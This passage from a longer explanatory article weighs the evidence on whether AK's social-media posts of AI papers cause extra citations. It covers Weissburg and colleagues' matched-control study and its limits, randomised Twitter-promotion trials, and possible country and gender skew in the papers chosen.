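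They put this at 2–3% of everything on arXiv, which also covers physics, mathematics and other subjects. The share of AI papers is much higher. Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026) report in *GitScholar* that the four main AI categories had about 94,500 papers in the year to mid-June 2025, or about 7,900 a month. At that rate, October's 923 papers would be more than one in nine. The true share was probably a little lower, since the number of AI papers keeps rising. Even so, a reader who wants only the day's few best papers now has to rely on the votes.

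It is unclear how many of these papers Khaliq still picks. Hugging Face names the submitter of each paper, and akhaliq appears alongside other users such as taesiri. Du and colleagues' dataset leaves out the submitter, so it can't show how akhaliq's share of submissions has changed.

### Do papers get more citations when AK shares them?

Weissburg and colleagues tried to answer this by pairing each shared paper with a control, a similar paper that the account hadn't shared. In the final version of the study, both papers had to be free to read and come from the same year and the same conference or journal. They also had to have a similar number of authors, and first authors with similar citation records. From the remaining candidates, a program chose the paper closest in topic by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from each title and abstract so that texts on similar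 subjects get similar numbers.

Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for the controls. That ratio of 1.7 is below the "2-3 times" in the study's abstract, which covers both AK's and Komatsuzaki's accounts. The gap was wider for papers that Komatsuzaki shared, with medians of 31 and 12 in the study's first version.

The papers AK shared tended to have more citations than the controls, but the two groups overlapped a lot, which the medians don't show. In the first version, Weissburg and colleagues also calculated Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random shared paper has more citations than a random control, minus the chance that it has fewer. For AK it was 0.227. If ties are ignored, the shared paper would have more citations about 61% of the time and the control about 39%.

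Alternatively, AK may pick papers that would have been widely cited anyway. Existing citations can't have guided most of these choices, since the two accounts shared more than 95% of their papers before anyone had cited them, according to the poster by Weissburg and colleagues. But someone who looks through new papers every day may get good at guessing which ones other researchers will like. Scientists on Twitter seem to choose papers this way. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) covers 16.3 million of their tweets and retweets about research, and the papers they tweeted tended to be highly cited for their field and year. This tendency was stronger among scientists with the most followers.

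Comparing the two accounts also gives weak evidence that selectivity explains part of the gap. Komatsuzaki shared far fewer papers and had the larger gap, but followers may also pay more attention to each post when there are fewer of them.

### What the matching misses

Some of the matched pairs are less alike than the method suggests. One paper Komatsuzaki shared describes Singularity, Microsoft's worldwide system for scheduling AI computing jobs. Its control describes Edge Impulse, a platform for running machine learning on very small devices. Both are about machine-learning infrastructure, and the program matched them closely, but the Singularity paper would probably interest more people at large AI labs.

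The author matching is also incomplete, because Weissburg and colleagues used the record of the first author. In this field the first author is often a student, and a well-known supervisor tends to come last. A paper by a student in a famous group could therefore have a control by a student in an obscure one, and well-known senior authors may be more common among the shared papers than among the controls. The author who appeared most often in AK's posts, the Berkeley robotics researcher Sergey Levine, had 85 papers, less than 1% of the total, so AK wasn't simply following a few stars. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't match on institution either, because too many papers lacked good data on where the authors worked.

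They tried to deal with such hidden differences by using the scores that conference reviewers gave the papers. A reviewer's score should reflect a paper's quality, but a post by AK shouldn't change it. If the shared papers were better to begin with, they should have higher scores, and the researchers can subtract that advantage from the gap in citations:

$$\text{effect} = E[Y_1 - N_1] - E[Y_0 - N_0]$$

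Here $Y$ is whether a paper is highly cited, $N$ is its review score on a comparable scale, and $E$ is the average. The subscript 1 marks shared papers and 0 marks controls. If 60% of shared papers and 45% of controls were highly cited, and 52% of shared papers and 50% of controls had high review scores, the gap would be 15 percentage points for citations and 2 for reviews. The estimated effect of the posts would be the difference, 13 points.

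In the real data, before this correction, the share of papers that were "highly cited" differed between the groups by 19, 16 or 9 percentage points, depending on which of three cut-offs was used. Review scores hardly differed between the groups, so the correction should reduce the gap only slightly. Weissburg and colleagues show the corrected estimates only in a chart, and conclude that sharing has a significant causal effect.

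That conclusion depends on only 939 of the 7,222 pairs (13%), because the rest lacked review scores for both papers. Weissburg and colleagues found no significant difference in citation patterns between this subset and the other pairs.

A bigger problem is that the formula can remove an advantage only if reviewers notice it and it affects their scores as much as it affects citations. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) gives good reason to doubt this. Researchers who had submitted several papers to a conference ranked them, and the papers they ranked higher later got more citations, even among papers with similar review scores. So the researchers knew something about their papers' prospects that the scores didn't capture. Khaliq may notice some of this too, from a striking video or a suddenly popular topic.

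Released code is another possible explanation for the gap. Guandalino and colleagues found that GitHub projects mention nearly all of the 1% of AI papers with the most citations after a year, whereas 23% of AI papers get no mention there. GitHub activity in the first week or two after publication predicted later citations at least as well as the authors' reputations did, and better than an older public collection of tweets from 2010 to 2019, mostly from before AK's posts. Khaliq built demos from other people's code and so may have favoured papers that came with code. If so, the code may explain part of the gap. It's hard to be sure, because some of the stars on a paper's GitHub page could come from people who found it through AK's post.

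### What happened when researchers chose the papers at random

Choosing papers at random removes the problem, because the person posting can't favor papers that are likely to be cited anyway. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment this way with their own Twitter accounts, reported in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The 11 life scientists each had between about 4,000 and 39,000 followers at the start. Each took one journal, and in each of ten rounds a coordinator drew five of its new papers at random. The scientist tweeted about the first paper and not the other four.

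The tweets did reach people: in the five journals with download data, the tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, they averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar, against 12.0 for the controls. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers, instead of 110, to detect an effect that small. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect, but they would probably have detected one as large as AK's gap of about 70%.

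Three other randomised trials found no effect on citations:

- Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020), in *If I tweet will you cite later?*, followed papers from a public health journal for at least two years. The journal had only 403 Twitter followers when the trial began.
- Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, posted about 89 papers and held back 88. After two years, the promoted papers had slightly fewer citations, 5.35 against 7.09, a difference that was not statistically significant. They hadn't gained any downloads either.
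- *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covers a trial with 162 papers. The median after about a year was one citation in both groups.

These results are weak evidence about AK. The posts in the neurosurgery trial didn't even increase downloads, so there was no reason to expect them to increase citations. That journal's account still had fewer than 3,500 followers in 2023, three years after the posts.

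Some trials did find that promoted papers were cited more. Branch and colleagues describe one in cardiology in which promoted papers got 12% more citations, although they were also free to read for a day. In another, on heart and chest surgery, 13 accounts tweeted about each promoted paper, and these papers gained 3.1 citations in a year, against 0.7 for the others. Critics who reanalysed the results dispute both findings, but the surgeons stand by theirs.

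Weissburg and colleagues respond to the negative trials by arguing that machine-learning researchers use X more than people in the fields those trials covered, and that the two accounts they studied are much bigger. Both points are fair. A typical tweet in Branch and colleagues' experiment led to 18 clicks on the paper, so even one extra citation would be unlikely. Branch and colleagues also note that about half the followers of a large science account are usually members of the public, who don't write papers. AK's posts are little more than titles and links, which probably appeal mainly to people who work in the field.

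A 12% gain would lift the controls' 14 citations to about 16, well short of 24. The effect of AK's posts may well be several times larger than that, but no one has run an experiment to measure it. Khaliq could do so by making a shortlist each morning and choosing at random which papers to post. Without such an experiment, the most reasonable reading is that AK's posts bring some papers extra citations, but fewer than the full gap suggests. Since 2023, it has also been unclear what counts as AK's influence, because a paper that appears on both X and Daily Papers may owe some of its readers to the votes and the daily email.

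### Whose papers AK shares

If the posts do bring citations, it matters whose papers AK chooses. Weissburg and colleagues assigned each paper to the country where most of its authors' institutions were, and compared the results with Stanford University's figures for AI preprints worldwide. Papers from the United States made up a much larger share of AK's selection than of the worldwide total.

The comparison is rough. Weissburg and colleagues couldn't establish a country for many papers, and they warn that researchers at a foreign branch of an American company often count as American because of where the company is headquartered. The comparison also doesn't show whether AK preferred American papers to equally good ones from elsewhere.

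The researchers used a tool to guess first authors' gender from their names and online photographs. Of the first authors in AK's selection whom the tool could classify, 80% were men, compared with 77% of new doctorates and 76% of faculty in a survey of computing departments in the United States. This difference of three or four points is small, given that the tool is less accurate for non-Western names and AK's selection comes from all over the world.

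Weissburg and colleagues write that their analysis "does not suggest influencers currently exhibit bias". They worry that so much attention depends on so few people, and they urge both accounts to show a wide range of topics and authors. They also mention that such accounts may have commercial interests, which they trust the owners to manage. AK's X profile invites messages about promotion, but this isn't evidence that anyone has paid for a post.

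Khaliq doesn't appear to have explained in public how the papers are chosen, or to have expressed a view on the risks of AI.
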